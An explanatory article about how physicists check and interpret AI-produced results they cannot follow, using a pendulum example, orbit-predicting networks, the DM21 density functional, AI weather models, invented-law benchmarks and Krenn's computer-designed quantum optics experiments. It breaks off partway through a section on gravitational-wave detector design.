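# How physicists check and explain AI discoveries whose reasoning they cannot follow

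## What is missing when an AI gives a result without its reasoning?

Physicists use artificial intelligence to predict measurements, design experiments, search for formulas and write proofs. Some of the results are opaque, meaning that physicists can use or test them but no person can follow how the machine reached them. Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, warns that computers will produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand, probably in the near future. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because he thinks the whole goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he suggests that tools, possibly AI systems themselves, might break such solutions into pieces that people can manage. Krenn's warning comes from *The Prediction Revolution*, a December 2026 book by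 the journalist Grace Huckins. MIT Technology Review published an excerpt, which Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises.

AI has already found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors that nobody could explain, according to Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein Mensch mehr versteht*. Krenn and Champion (2026) write in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that learning from computer-designed solutions can be extremely hard, although laboratories have built many of the computer-designed experiments. Logan Wright, whose group at Yale lets an AI run laser experiments on rubidium atoms, expects AI to soon design an experiment that humans cannot understand, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*

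Prediction and understanding did not always go together before AI, although The Living Library's description of Huckins's book says they did for centuries, until AI tools separated them. Millions of people take the diabetes drug metformin, yet Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* points out that after some 70 years nobody fully understands how it works. But doctors had more than a bare answer, because herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials came first. They therefore know that metformin works and have a fair idea of when to prescribe it.

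### Correctness, domain of validity and explanation

A physicist who wants to understand a result wants to know whether it is correct, where it applies, and why it holds. A result is correct if its numbers agree with measurements or, for a theorem, if it is true. Its domain of validity is the range of conditions within which a formula or model gives correct answers. An explanation of why the result holds lets a person work out what would change if the circumstances did. Physicists usually get all three from a derivation, a chain of steps from stated assumptions to a result, in which a reader can check each step.

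Take a pendulum, a small weight on a light rod 1 m long. The school formula for the time of one full swing, there and back, is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth. It gives 2.006 s. The derivation starts from the pull of gravity along the arc, which accelerates the weight back towards the bottom by g sin θ, where θ is the angle from the vertical. Since the weight moves on a circle of radius L, the angle obeys

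θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ

where θ″ is the rate at which the angular speed changes. This equation is awkward to solve, so the derivation replaces sin θ by θ itself, measured in radians. For small angles that costs almost nothing (at 5° the two differ by about 0.1%). What remains is the equation of a simple oscillation. Its solution, θ = θ₀ cos(t√(g/L)) for a pendulum released from rest at the angle θ₀, repeats each time t√(g/L) grows by 2π, and that gives the formula.

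The replacement also limits the formula to small swings. At 60° the angle is 1.047 radians but its sine is only 0.866, so the formula uses too strong a pull and the real pendulum must be slower. Keeping the next term of the approximation multiplies the period by 1 + θ₀²/16, an increase of 6.9% at 60°. The exact increase is 7.3%, which gives a period of 2.153 s. A reader of the derivation therefore knows, without timing a large swing, that the formula fails for large swings, that it predicts too short a period, and roughly how large the error is.

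Suppose that someone times pendulums of many lengths, never letting one swing past 5°, and puts the results in a table. For a 1 m pendulum, the table also gives 2.006 s, to within a millisecond. For small swings, nobody could tell the table's results from the formula's. But someone who looks up a 1 m pendulum swinging at 60° finds the same 2.006 s, with no indication that the figure applies only to small swings. A clock built on that figure with a pendulum swinging at 60° would lose about four minutes an hour.

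The owner of the table can repair it by timing larger swings. That works, provided it occurs to the owner to vary the angle, and the derivation is what would have suggested it. (Derivations have blind spots of their own. This one also assumes that there is no air resistance and that the rod does not stretch, and a careless author may leave such things out.)

The derivation also explains the result. The weight's mass cancels out of the equation, which is why a heavy pendulum and a light one swing at the same rate. The same kind of equation describes any system whose restoring pull grows in proportion to its displacement, so all such systems oscillate in the same way. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, contrasts Ptolemy's circles upon circles, which predicted the positions of the planets well for a thousand years, with Newton's single law of gravitation, which applies to the planets,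 falling apples and the tides.

Not every job needs all of this. In Malone's *AI's black box problem*, the Glasgow theorist David Sutherland ranks being able to reproduce a model's outputs above seeing how it works inside. That ranking is sensible for guarding against false claims, but someone who repeats the small swings in the pendulum table will get the same times and still learn nothing about large swings.

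Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, argue that how well people need to understand a model depends on its task. In their view, a surrogate, which is a fast model that physicists often train to imitate a slow simulation, can stay a black box as long as its users know its range of validity and how it fails. For a genuine discovery, they also require that people can see how the model reaches its output and connect what they see with existing knowledge. They treat a trained model and Newton's laws as functions from inputs to predictions that differ only in size. The same is true of the table and the formula, but the table lacks the page of reasoning that came with the formula.

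### Four forms of opaque result

An opaque result can be a trained network, a design, a formula or a long text, and what is hidden differs among them. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque when a person does not, or cannot, know its relevant steps. But a person can also follow the process and still not understand its product. The Asimov Press essay makes this distinction between seeing inside a model and understanding its output.

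A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. If the network's makers share it, anyone can print out every parameter, so in a literal sense nothing is secret. What is hidden is the meaning of the numbers. Between input and output the network computes latent variables, quantities that summarise its input and need not match any quantity people use. A network that predicts pendulums might carry something like the energy of the swing, or some mixture of angle and speed for which no one has a name. With a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, it is also hard to tell which conditions the training data covered, and so where its answers stop being reliable. Interpretability is the research that tries to explain what a trained network has learned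 and how it computes its outputs. (Gambhir and colleagues keep that word for a model's structure and use "explainability" for the link to scientific knowledge.)

How much the missing reasoning matters depends on what physicists already know from theory. In the search for the Higgs boson, they knew which signal they wanted and trained algorithms to pick it out from the background. Malone reports that reaching the same sensitivity without machine learning would have required between 15% and 125% more data. In newer searches, physicists train a network on ordinary collisions and use it to flag unusual ones. ATLAS, a large experiment at CERN, published such a search in 2024 and found no significant deviation from known physics. If it had found one, physicists would have had a set of unusual events but no theory to explain what made them unusual.

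AI finds designs for physics experiments by searching through combinations of components. When Krenn was a student in Vienna, neither he nor anyone else in his group could find an arrangement of equipment that would show the quantum effects they were after. He described the available components mathematically and left a program running overnight to try combinations, and by morning it had produced a proposal that met the criteria. In stol.it's *Künstliche Intelligenz schlägt neue Physik-Experimente vor*, Krenn describes the task as a gigantic optimisation problem, quite unlike the work of a chatbot, which gives statistically likely answers. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial supera a científicos en el diseño de experimentos* (2026) explains that the method depends on computers being able to simulate the physics of each candidate in a reasonable time. A design found this way lists every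 mirror and laser, and the simulator uses ordinary textbook equations, but physicists still don't know which parts are needed, which are leftovers of the search, and what principle joins them. To find out, they have to reverse-engineer the design, working back from the finished result to the principle that makes it work.

A formula fitted to data may be short and easy to read, but it doesn't show where its constants come from or why it has this shape rather than another that fits the same points equally well. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits data or reproduces a network's outputs. Run on the small-swing pendulum table, it might well return T = 2.006√L, with T in seconds and L in metres. That is correct, and it is simpler than the school formula. But the constant 2.006 is really 2π/√g, and since nobody varied gravity in the data, the fitted formula doesn't show that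 the period depends on gravity. On the Moon, a 1 m pendulum has a period of about 4.9 s, but a person who has only the fit would still expect 2.006 s.

Language models, networks trained on text to produce text, write out their steps and are now good at physics. Suvrat Raju, a theorist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected unpublished research problems that take leading physicists about a day each. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. Gambhir and colleagues say that users can neither interpret nor explain common language models, and would use them as assistants to science rather than as scientific models. Physicists may still be able to use a model's derivation, because they can check the text without understanding the model. But if the calculation is very long, a reader can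 check any one line and still not know whether all the lines are correct, or which few the argument depends on most.

A computer can take over the line-by-line checking of a proof if a person or an AI first formalises it. Formalising a mathematical statement or proof means translating it into a programming language, such as Lean, that lets a computer check every step. The idea behind the proof may stay as obscure as before, as it has with the 2026 proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics underlying the nuclear forces, exists.

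### Checks that need no derivation

Someone who has a result but no derivation can still check a good deal about it. The table below shows each of the main checks applied to the pendulum.

| Check | On the pendulum | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| New data | Time real swings at 60°, outside the range that produced the table. | The result holds, or fails, under the conditions that someone has now measured. |
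| Simulation | Step θ″ = −(g/L) sin θ forward on a computer, which gives 2.153 s at 60°. | The result agrees with the equations in the simulator, which may themselves leave something out. |
| Limiting cases | Shrink the swing towards zero, where the period must approach 2.006 s, or release the weight from almost upright, where the period must grow without limit. | The result joins up with what physicists already know at the extremes. |
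| Conservation laws | Compare the speed at the bottom of a 60° swing with the 3.13 m/s that conservation of energy requires. | A result that breaks the law is wrong, though many wrong results break no law. |
| Independent recalculation | Work out the period by another route, for instance from the energy instead of the forces. | The answer does not come from a slip peculiar to one calculation. |
| Machine-checked proof | Prove in Lean that the simplified equation has solutions of period 2π√(L/g). | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, whether or not a real pendulum meets them. |

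New data provides the strongest evidence when the prediction was made first. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) describes the two early tests of general relativity. Einstein's theory accounted for the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 arcseconds per century, without being adjusted to fit it, but physicists still wanted a prediction of something nobody had measured. The theory also predicted the bending of starlight, which astronomers checked at the eclipse of 1919. Training adjusts a network's parameters to fit its examples, so matching those examples is very weak evidence for the network, weaker than Mercury's orbit was for Einstein's theory.

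Recalculation is a useful check only if it uses a different method, because running the same network again on the same data repeats its mistakes. Even then, if the two methods disagree, either may be wrong. The News International reports that researchers at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 AI answers marked wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors. Many of the others were marked wrong because of incorrect reference answers, ambiguous definitions or faulty grading.

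The same report notes that formalisation has helped mathematics move faster, but physics has only begun to use it. Even a complete machine-checked proof would settle less in physics than in mathematics. As Science 2.0 puts it, a valid proof settles a mathematical question whatever the universe is like, while a consistent physical theory may not describe our universe.

Admir Greljo, a particle theorist at the University of Basel, argues in Malone's article that people could verify the work of a fully autonomous AI scientist by repeating its calculations and testing its predictions. That seems right for checking whether a result is correct. Its domain of validity is harder to establish, because each test covers only one combination of conditions. If a result might depend on ten conditions, testing every combination of five settings for each would take almost ten million experiments. Physicists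 would have to choose which ones to run, and to choose well they need some idea of why the result holds. Anyone who has read the derivation for the pendulum, for example, knows to vary the angle and leave the mass alone.

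## Does accurate prediction show that a model has found the law?

A model can predict accurately without having found the law, because many different laws can agree on all the data that anyone has collected. Suppose an astronomer knows only Earth's orbit, treats it as a circle, and wants to work out how the Sun's pull weakens with distance. Let the pull accelerate a planet by k/rⁿ, where r is the planet's distance from the Sun and k and n are the numbers to find. A planet circling at speed v accelerates towards the Sun at v²/r and takes a time T = 2πr/v to go round. Setting v²/r equal to k/rⁿ gives

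T = 2π√(rⁿ⁺¹/k)

For any n, the astronomer can pick a k that makes T one year at Earth's distance. A force that falls as 1/r² therefore fits Earth's orbit perfectly, and so does a force that falls as 1/r³. Mars tells them apart. With r in units of Earth's distance and T in years, the formula becomes T = √(rⁿ⁺¹), and Mars is at r = 1.524. The 1/r² force gives √(1.524³) = 1.88 years and the 1/r³ force gives √(1.524⁴) = 2.32 years. Mars takes 1.88 years, so 1/r³ is wrong, but another century spent timing Earth's year would never have shown it. (Earth's real orbit is slightly elliptical, and its distance from the Sun varies by about 3%. That would be enough for a careful astronomer, since under a 1/r³ force a planet that strays from an exact circle spirals into the Sun or away from it.)

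*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares an even starker pair, an inverse-square pull and a spring-like pull that grows with distance. At one radius and speed, both produce the same circular motion, so even an endless, perfect recording of it can't be used to tell them apart. But if the experimenter releases the object from rest at twice that radius, the spring-like pull is eight times stronger. In the paper's units, the positions predicted by the two laws differ by 0.138 after a time of 0.4. If each measurement has a typical error of 0.1, the experimenter would choose the wrong law about a quarter of the time from a single reading, and only about 1.5% of the time from the average of ten releases.

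Yuan and Liu also prove that, within a suitably bounded class of candidate laws, an experimenter can recover the true law to any accuracy if and only if some permitted experiment separates every pair of candidates. This holds for any learning method, so using a bigger network doesn't remove the requirement. It also explains why a network's accuracy on examples held back from training, the usual test, is weak evidence that it has found a law. Those examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, such as more years of Earth's orbit.

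A network may learn something other than the law even when its data are sufficient to identify the law. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) contrasts two ways to fit the same records of a planet's position in the sky. One draws a smooth curve through the recorded points without representing any orbit. The other computes where Earth and the planet are in space and uses those positions to work out the planet's direction as seen from Earth.

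### A network trained on simulated orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned Newton's mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict the next position in each sequence. The transformer had 109 million parameters and received each coordinate as one of 7,000 numbered bins.

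The network predicted very well, with an R² above 0.9999 on new solar systems. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. One step ahead, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about a thousand times smaller.

To find out what the network's predictions were based on, Vafa and colleagues adapted it to new tasks using very little data. They call the way a learning method tends to fill the gaps between examples its inductive bias. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next. The researchers made 100 small data sets, each with answers that were a simple function of those quantities, and trained a separate copy of the network on each. If the network had relied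 on the Newtonian state of an orbit, the copies would have consistently given nearly the same answer for two orbits in nearly the same state. Instead, they often gave different answers for orbits in similar states and similar answers for orbits in very different states.

They also had the network predict the gravitational force directly. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 simulated systems, they ran symbolic regression on the network's predictions of the size of the force. Five random samples of systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, and three of the five did not contain the distance. As a control, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression on its predictions returned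 the correct law for all five samples.

The test shows that the network's force predictions did not follow Newton's law, or any one formula across the samples. The strange formulas are not evidence that the network contains a law made of nested cosines, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow no short rule.

The comparison with the control was also unfair. A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier star, so a network given only positions can barely infer the mass, while the control was given the masses. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by giving the network two true forces from every test system, which left only the effect of distance to work out. They also repeated the experiment with 10 million pairs of bodies of comparable mass, but the resulting force law was again wrong, with force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

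The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the term "foundation model", fairly, since the model was a small network trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues did also test three chatbots of the time, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each one 450 positions of a planet and ten of the true force values, without saying that these were forces, and asked for the other values. Most of the answers were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and far stronger models have since replaced all three chatbots, so the results are weak evidence about current models. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says the team asked whether models have made the leap from prediction to understanding so far, and left open whether they can.

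Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the networks instead learn just enough to do their training task. Networks trained on transcripts of the board game Othello nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

### Why the network missed Newton's law

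*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to the numbered bins. An untrained network starts with no information that bins 3,000 and 3,001 are neighbours, and has to learn this from data. When Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa's team had released, they could recover a coordinate from its internal code for the bins with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents position this imprecisely can't calculate distances well, so it can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

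The researchers replaced the bins with decimal numbers. This made small errors compound over long forecasts, so they added noise to the training inputs to make the network robust to its own mistakes. The new networks forecast better than the ones with bins, but they still did not learn Newton's law. Given the last 100 positions, a network in effect fitted an ellipse. The researchers could read the ellipse's dimensions from its internal numbers with an R² of 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When they restricted the network to the last two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse's dimensions.

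The researchers chose two positions because, under Newton's law, the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one over a short interval. They used a general feature of the right answer to get the network to find it. Physicists often have that sort of knowledge, since many laws work locally in time. But if they had selected the network by forecast accuracy alone, they would have discarded the Newtonian one, because the networks that fitted ellipses predicted orbits better than the ones that computed forces.

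The two teams also tested for different things. Liu and colleagues looked for quantities that they could read out of the network. Vafa and colleagues had already argued that such a readout can't show which of those quantities the network uses, and had instead tested how it adapts to new tasks. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a researcher using their method has to know which quantity to look for. Vafa's test has the same limit, since it needs a candidate law to compare the network with. Liu and colleagues' work explains the original failure well but does not overturn the finding itself.

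Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, used a similar set-up, including the bins, but changed what the network was trained on. They scored the direction of the predicted forces on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means at right angles to the true force. Their plain network averaged 0.337 after adaptation, in line with Vafa's result. A version that used positions relative to the star, and was also trained on how each body moves from one step to the next, averaged 0.544. That is better, but a single prediction 57° off would score the same, and the figure comes from one training run.

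Their forecasts also show that a more accurate network can fit a physical law less well. An orbiting planet's angular momentum should stay constant. The network that predicted positions most accurately had less than a third of the squared error of a simpler version, yet the angular momentum in its orbits drifted more, 0.61 against 0.45 on their scale.

### The dispute over a learned rule for electrons

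In chemistry, it can be hard to agree on which test cases are really new, whereas researchers working with simulated orbits can always generate another one. Density functional theory lets chemists calculate a molecule's energy from the density of its electrons, without tracking every electron separately. It relies on a rule called the exchange-correlation functional, whose exact form nobody knows. People have proposed more than 400 approximations to it, according to Skoltech's *Scientists doubt that DeepMind’s AI is as good for fractional-charge systems* (2022). Many of these approximations spread electrons out too much. For example, they place a fraction of one of sodium's electrons on a chlorine atom even when the two atoms are infinitely far apart.

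In December 2021, DeepMind published DM21, a functional in the form of a neural network. Its training data included 1,161 energies of molecules and reactions, and 1,074 energies of imaginary systems with fractional charge or spin, such as a hydrogen atom with half an electron. Physicists know from theory how the exact functional would treat these systems. DeepMind (2021) reported that this training eliminated the smearing. In one example, a popular conventional functional spread a charge over two neighbouring molecules, while DM21 put it on one. DM21 was also more accurate than four widely used functionals on a set of tests in which two atoms move apart until their bond breaks. A version trained without the fractional systems did much worse on those tests.

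Gerasimov, Losev and colleagues (2022), in *Comment on "Pushing the frontiers of density functionals"*, replied that the bond-breaking tests were too close to the training data. Take two hydrogen nuclei that share one electron and pull them far apart. Each half then looks like a hydrogen atom with half an electron, and DM21 had trained on exactly that. They put the hidden overlap at about 50% and concluded that good scores there mainly show memorisation. They also disputed the other evidence:

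- For a pair of DNA bases, nobody knows how far the charge should really spread, so there was no correct answer to compare with.
- For a chain of 24 hydrogen atoms, they could not reproduce DM21's solution. The version without fractional training gave two solutions, and the one that came up by default was the less stable, by 44.4 kcal/mol.
- On a standard set of tests for smearing, DM21 did better than that version throughout, but its errors grew as the atoms moved apart.

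In the abstract of *Response to Comment on "Pushing the frontiers of density functionals"* (2022), DeepMind's team rejects the critics' use of the 50% figure and calls their points either incorrect or irrelevant to the main conclusions.

The critics are more convincing about widely separated atoms, where the test case and the training case are physically almost the same. At shorter distances, where the bond is only partly broken, the fractional atoms don't supply the answer, so the tests do measure whether DM21 can generalise. A chemist who only wants to calculate stretched molecules may not care whether the model has memorised the answer, but this matters to anyone who wants to use DM21 on new kinds of molecule. Gerasimov and colleagues proposed comparing the two versions on an independent set of fractional-electron tests.

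Later tests by other groups gave mixed results. *How good are recent density functionals for ground and excited states* (2022) tested DM21 on ions with a single electron, for which physicists know the exact energy, and found it inconsistent, with larger ground-state errors for heavy ions than for light ones. In *Localised and Delocalised Charge Distribution in a Diamine Cation* (2025), researchers roughly matched DM21's energies for one difficult charged molecule by changing a single number in an ordinary functional from 0.25 to 0.32, so DM21's success in that case did not require new physics. *On the practical applicability of modern DFT functionals for chemical computations* (2025) warns that accurate energies do not guarantee accurate molecular shapes. Another paper reports in its title that the "Deep Mind 21 functional does not extrapolate to transition metal chemistry".

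Microsoft researchers trained a later functional, Skala, on a much larger collection of accurate reference calculations (*Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning*, 2025). Skala learned its own description of the electrons, whereas DM21 relied on eleven inputs chosen by people. The researchers report errors of about 1 kcal/mol or less for the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms, the accuracy chemists usually aim for. More learned functionals followed in 2026, including *ROSE* and the work in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*. Broader training data widens the range in which a functional is reliable, but chemists still have to test one class of material at a time to find the limits of that range.

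### Weather models and disturbances outside the record

AI weather models train on decades of real weather. Because meteorologists already have trusted equations for the atmosphere, they can disturb a model's atmosphere in ways that never occur in that record and check whether it reacts as physics requires. Hakim and Masanam (2024) ran such tests on Huawei's Pangu-Weather in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model*. They started from an averaged, steady atmosphere and added one disturbance at a time. A steady source of heat in the tropics produced the pattern of winds and waves that textbook theory predicts. Small areas of low pressure grew into hurricanes only if they started above a certain strength, and none grew when the researchers removed the moisture from the air.

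This is good evidence that the network has learned more than a catalogue of past weather. But Selz and Craig (2023) found that the same network, Pangu-Weather, does not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small disturbances. In the real atmosphere, this growth prevents anyone from forecasting the weather months ahead, so a physicist who relied on the network would wrongly conclude that forecasts could reach indefinitely far. For disturbances as large as today's measurement errors, Pangu-Weather mostly agreed with physics-based models.

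Sun and colleagues (2025) tested another model, FourCastNet, by removing training data instead of adding disturbances. They trained one version without any tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. It forecast everyday global weather about as well as the full version but could not forecast category 5 storms accurately, a failure that the overall accuracy score did not reveal. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model kept some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, describe a general weakness of this kind in which AI models tend to fit common conditions too closely and miss rare ones, because extreme events make up little of the training data.

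Experiments like these can show that a model behaves unphysically, and each test it passes slightly widens the range of conditions where it is known to be valid. But physicists need theory to know what the right response is.

### Benchmarks with invented laws

Language models raise a different problem, because their training data includes physics textbooks. A model that outputs 1/r² when given data on orbits may be reproducing the law from a textbook instead of deriving it from the data. Some researchers therefore test models on invented laws of nature, so that they know the right answer but it can't have been in the training data.

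NewtonBench (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2026) does this by altering known laws in 12 areas of physics. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the benchmark's 324 tasks, in which a model chooses its own experiments and has to recover the hidden equation. A task could, for instance, make gravity weaken with some power of distance other than the square. The tasks vary in how complicated the altered law is and in how many other equations surround it. Zheng and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 could recover many of the laws, but did far worse as the surrounding system grew more complicated. Even a little noise in the measurements made their results much worse. Models have become much more capable since then.

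*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) scores answers in two ways. A language model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, judges whether the submitted equation has the same form as the true law, ignoring the values of constants. The equation's predictions are also compared with the true law's on 5,000 inputs. The two scores can disagree because, on a narrow range of inputs, an equation of the wrong form may predict almost perfectly, while one of the right form with a bad constant predicts poorly. The prediction score adds 1 to each output and then compares the logarithms, so if the outputs are far smaller than 1, an answer that is wrong by a factor of two scores almost perfectly.

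A high score on both would be evidence that a model can work out a law from experiments, but it would not test much of what physicists do. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) points out that NewtonBench tells the model in advance which variables matter. Identifying those variables was a large part of the problem in the pendulum example. The altered laws also stay close to the textbook ones, so a model can get far by trying variations on formulas it knows.

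Other designs fill some of these gaps. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) puts the model in a simulated room with movable balls. Most scenes change one physical law, but one has ordinary physics and a grey tile that does nothing, which would expose a model that reports strange laws in every scene. *Model Discovery Agent* scores the model's predictions about interventions it has not tried, instead of comparing equations. This is the Mars test again, and it works even when nobody can write down the true law, as long as someone can run the new experiment.

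## How do physicists find out why an AI-designed experiment works?

Physicists explain a machine-made design by removing the parts that make no difference and looking for familiar devices in what remains. They then change the design to see whether it responds as their explanation predicts. Mario Krenn's group came to this method through MELVIN, the program that Krenn left running overnight as a student in Vienna. It designed experiments with entangled photons, which are particles of light that share a single quantum state, so measuring one can determine what a measurement on the others will show.

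### The design that looked like a bug

Krenn's group wanted three photons in the state

|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩

Each of the three photons in this state can take any of three values, but all three always take the same one. The values describe how the light wave twists around its direction of travel. Such states are called GHZ states, after the physicists Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger.

In *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015) had the program design experiments using two crystals that each emit entangled pairs of photons. The program placed beam splitters, mirrors, prisms and holograms at random along six light paths, which allows about 10¹⁵ arrangements. For each arrangement it tried, it calculated the resulting quantum state with exact algebra and checked it against the group's criteria. If the state met them, the program simplified and reported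 the design, and could store the arrangement as a component for later searches. In about 150 hours on a laptop, it found 51 designs for different kinds of entanglement, including the one the group wanted.

Because the program used algebra, the physicists could follow the state from one component to the next. In the GHZ design, each crystal's photon pair can take three values, so two pairs have nine combinations. A device that separates even values from odd ones removes four of these. The remaining components and detecting a fourth photon turn the other five into the three terms of the target state.

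Some of the strange features turned out to have simple explanations. In 50 of the 51 designs, one of the four photon paths never mixed with the others. This keeps unwanted events out of the count. When a single crystal emits both photon pairs, the unmixed path receives either two photons or none, so the four detectors can't all click, and the experiment counts only events in which they do. The program also sometimes used a beam splitter just to discard half the light, because the group had not included filters among the components it could use.

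The hardest case to explain came in early 2016. According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, Krenn expected two crystals, each making photon pairs entangled in three dimensions, to give at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. One of his program's designs gave far more, so he assumed the program had a bug.

He eventually traced the result to a technique from the early 1990s. Suppose that one crystal emits photons A and B, and that their paths run straight through a second crystal, which can emit C and D. If A's path overlaps exactly with C's, and B's with D's, nobody can tell from the detectors which crystal produced a pair. Quantum mechanics then adds the two possibilities before squaring to get a rate. If each crystal alone emits N pairs per second, the detectors register

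2N(1 + cos φ)

pairs per second, where φ is a phase that the experimenter controls by slightly delaying the light between the crystals. With N = 1,000, the rate can be anything from 4,000 down to zero.

MELVIN's design placed the two crystals inside an interferometer, which splits a light path in two and recombines it. Krenn realised that this was equivalent to using more than two crystals with overlapping paths, so his limit of nine did not apply. His group calls the principle path identity. Once they understood it, they could immediately generalise the design, which they could not have done from the printout alone.

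### Experiments drawn as graphs

While simplifying MELVIN's solution, the group noticed that they could draw it as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. In Krenn's version, each point is a photon path, and each line is a photon pair that a crystal can send down the two paths the line joins. The line's colour gives the photons' values, and its weight gives the strength and phase of that possibility. For every detector to receive one photon, the lines for the pairs that the crystals produce must touch each point exactly once. Mathematicians call such a set of lines a perfect matching, and each perfect matching contributes one term to the quantum state.

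Take four paths, a, b, c and d. Join a–b and c–d with lines of colour 0, and a–c and b–d with lines of colour 1. There are only two ways to cover all four points, so the state is

|0000⟩ + |1111⟩

Every crystal in this design is necessary, because deleting any line removes a term. If all four lines have the same colour, both matchings produce |0000⟩, and an experimenter can adjust a phase until the two terms cancel and the four detectors never click together. A team led by Lan-Tian Feng, at the University of Science and Technology of China, worked with Krenn to build a four-crystal experiment of this kind on a single chip, and collected data for more than 16 hours. Aephraim Steinberg, a Toronto experimentalist who was not involved, told Scientific American that as far as he knew no human had thought of this generalisation since the 1990s. Eric Cavalcanti of Griffith University was more cautious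 and thought such programs were still far from having new ideas of their own. In this case, people worked out the concept behind the arrangement that the program found.

Krenn and three colleagues built the graphs into a new program, Theseus, which they presented in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments* (2020). Theseus adjusts the weights of the lines to bring the state closer to the target, instead of trying random arrangements. It then deletes lines until removing any more would spoil the result. Krenn's group had needed days or weeks to understand some of MELVIN's designs, but could understand those from Theseus almost at once.

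Theseus deletes lines partly because faster searches can produce messier designs. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) recommended searching through separate arrangements, as MELVIN did, because people can often interpret the results, whereas adjusting continuous numbers is an efficient way to find good settings. Theseus uses the second, faster approach and then simplifies the design. Even when no single part can be removed from the simplified design, a completely different one may be smaller. According to *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), a later program, Klaus, treats part of the task as a logic problem and returns exact minimal set-ups.

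The next program, PyTheus, produced the collection in *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022). When Sören Arlt, a student of Krenn's, used it to design an experiment on entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never interacted, Krenn was again convinced that the answer was wrong. The design looked nothing like the one Anton Zeilinger had proposed in 1993. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* reports that the group found the design relied on interference between several photons, an idea from a different area of research, and was simpler than Zeilinger's. The group confirmed with a separate mathematical analysis that it should work, and in December 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's team in Nanjing built it and found that it did.

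### Turning detector design into an optimisation problem

Gravitational-wave detectors are much harder to design than tabletop experiments. LIGO, the American observatory that made the first detection in 2015, sends laser light down two 4 km arms at right angles and compares the light that returns. A passing wave changes an arm's length by less than the width of a proton.

In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in Physical Review X in April 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for better interferometer layouts. They count about 2.6 million possible layouts with one laser, two detectors and five mirrors or beam splitters, and more than a billion with eight mirrors or beam splitters. Each layout also has its own adjustable numbers, such as laser powers and distances. No computer can tune every layout one by one, and because there is no halfway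 stage between two layouts, a search has no indication of which direction leads to a better one.

The team avoided this problem by using a template they call a quasi-universal interferometer. It is a square grid in which each cell has four mirrors around a beam splitter or, in some cells, a Faraday isolator, which routes light differently depending on its direction. Light enters on three sides of the grid, and a detector sits on the fourth. A 3×3 grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers and a 5×5 grid has 463.

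A program can remove a mirror from a layout by gradually raising its transmission to 100%, because a mirror that lets all the light through has no effect. This allows the program to move from one layout to another in small steps. The design of LIGO Voyager, a planned successor to the present detector, is one setting of this grid.

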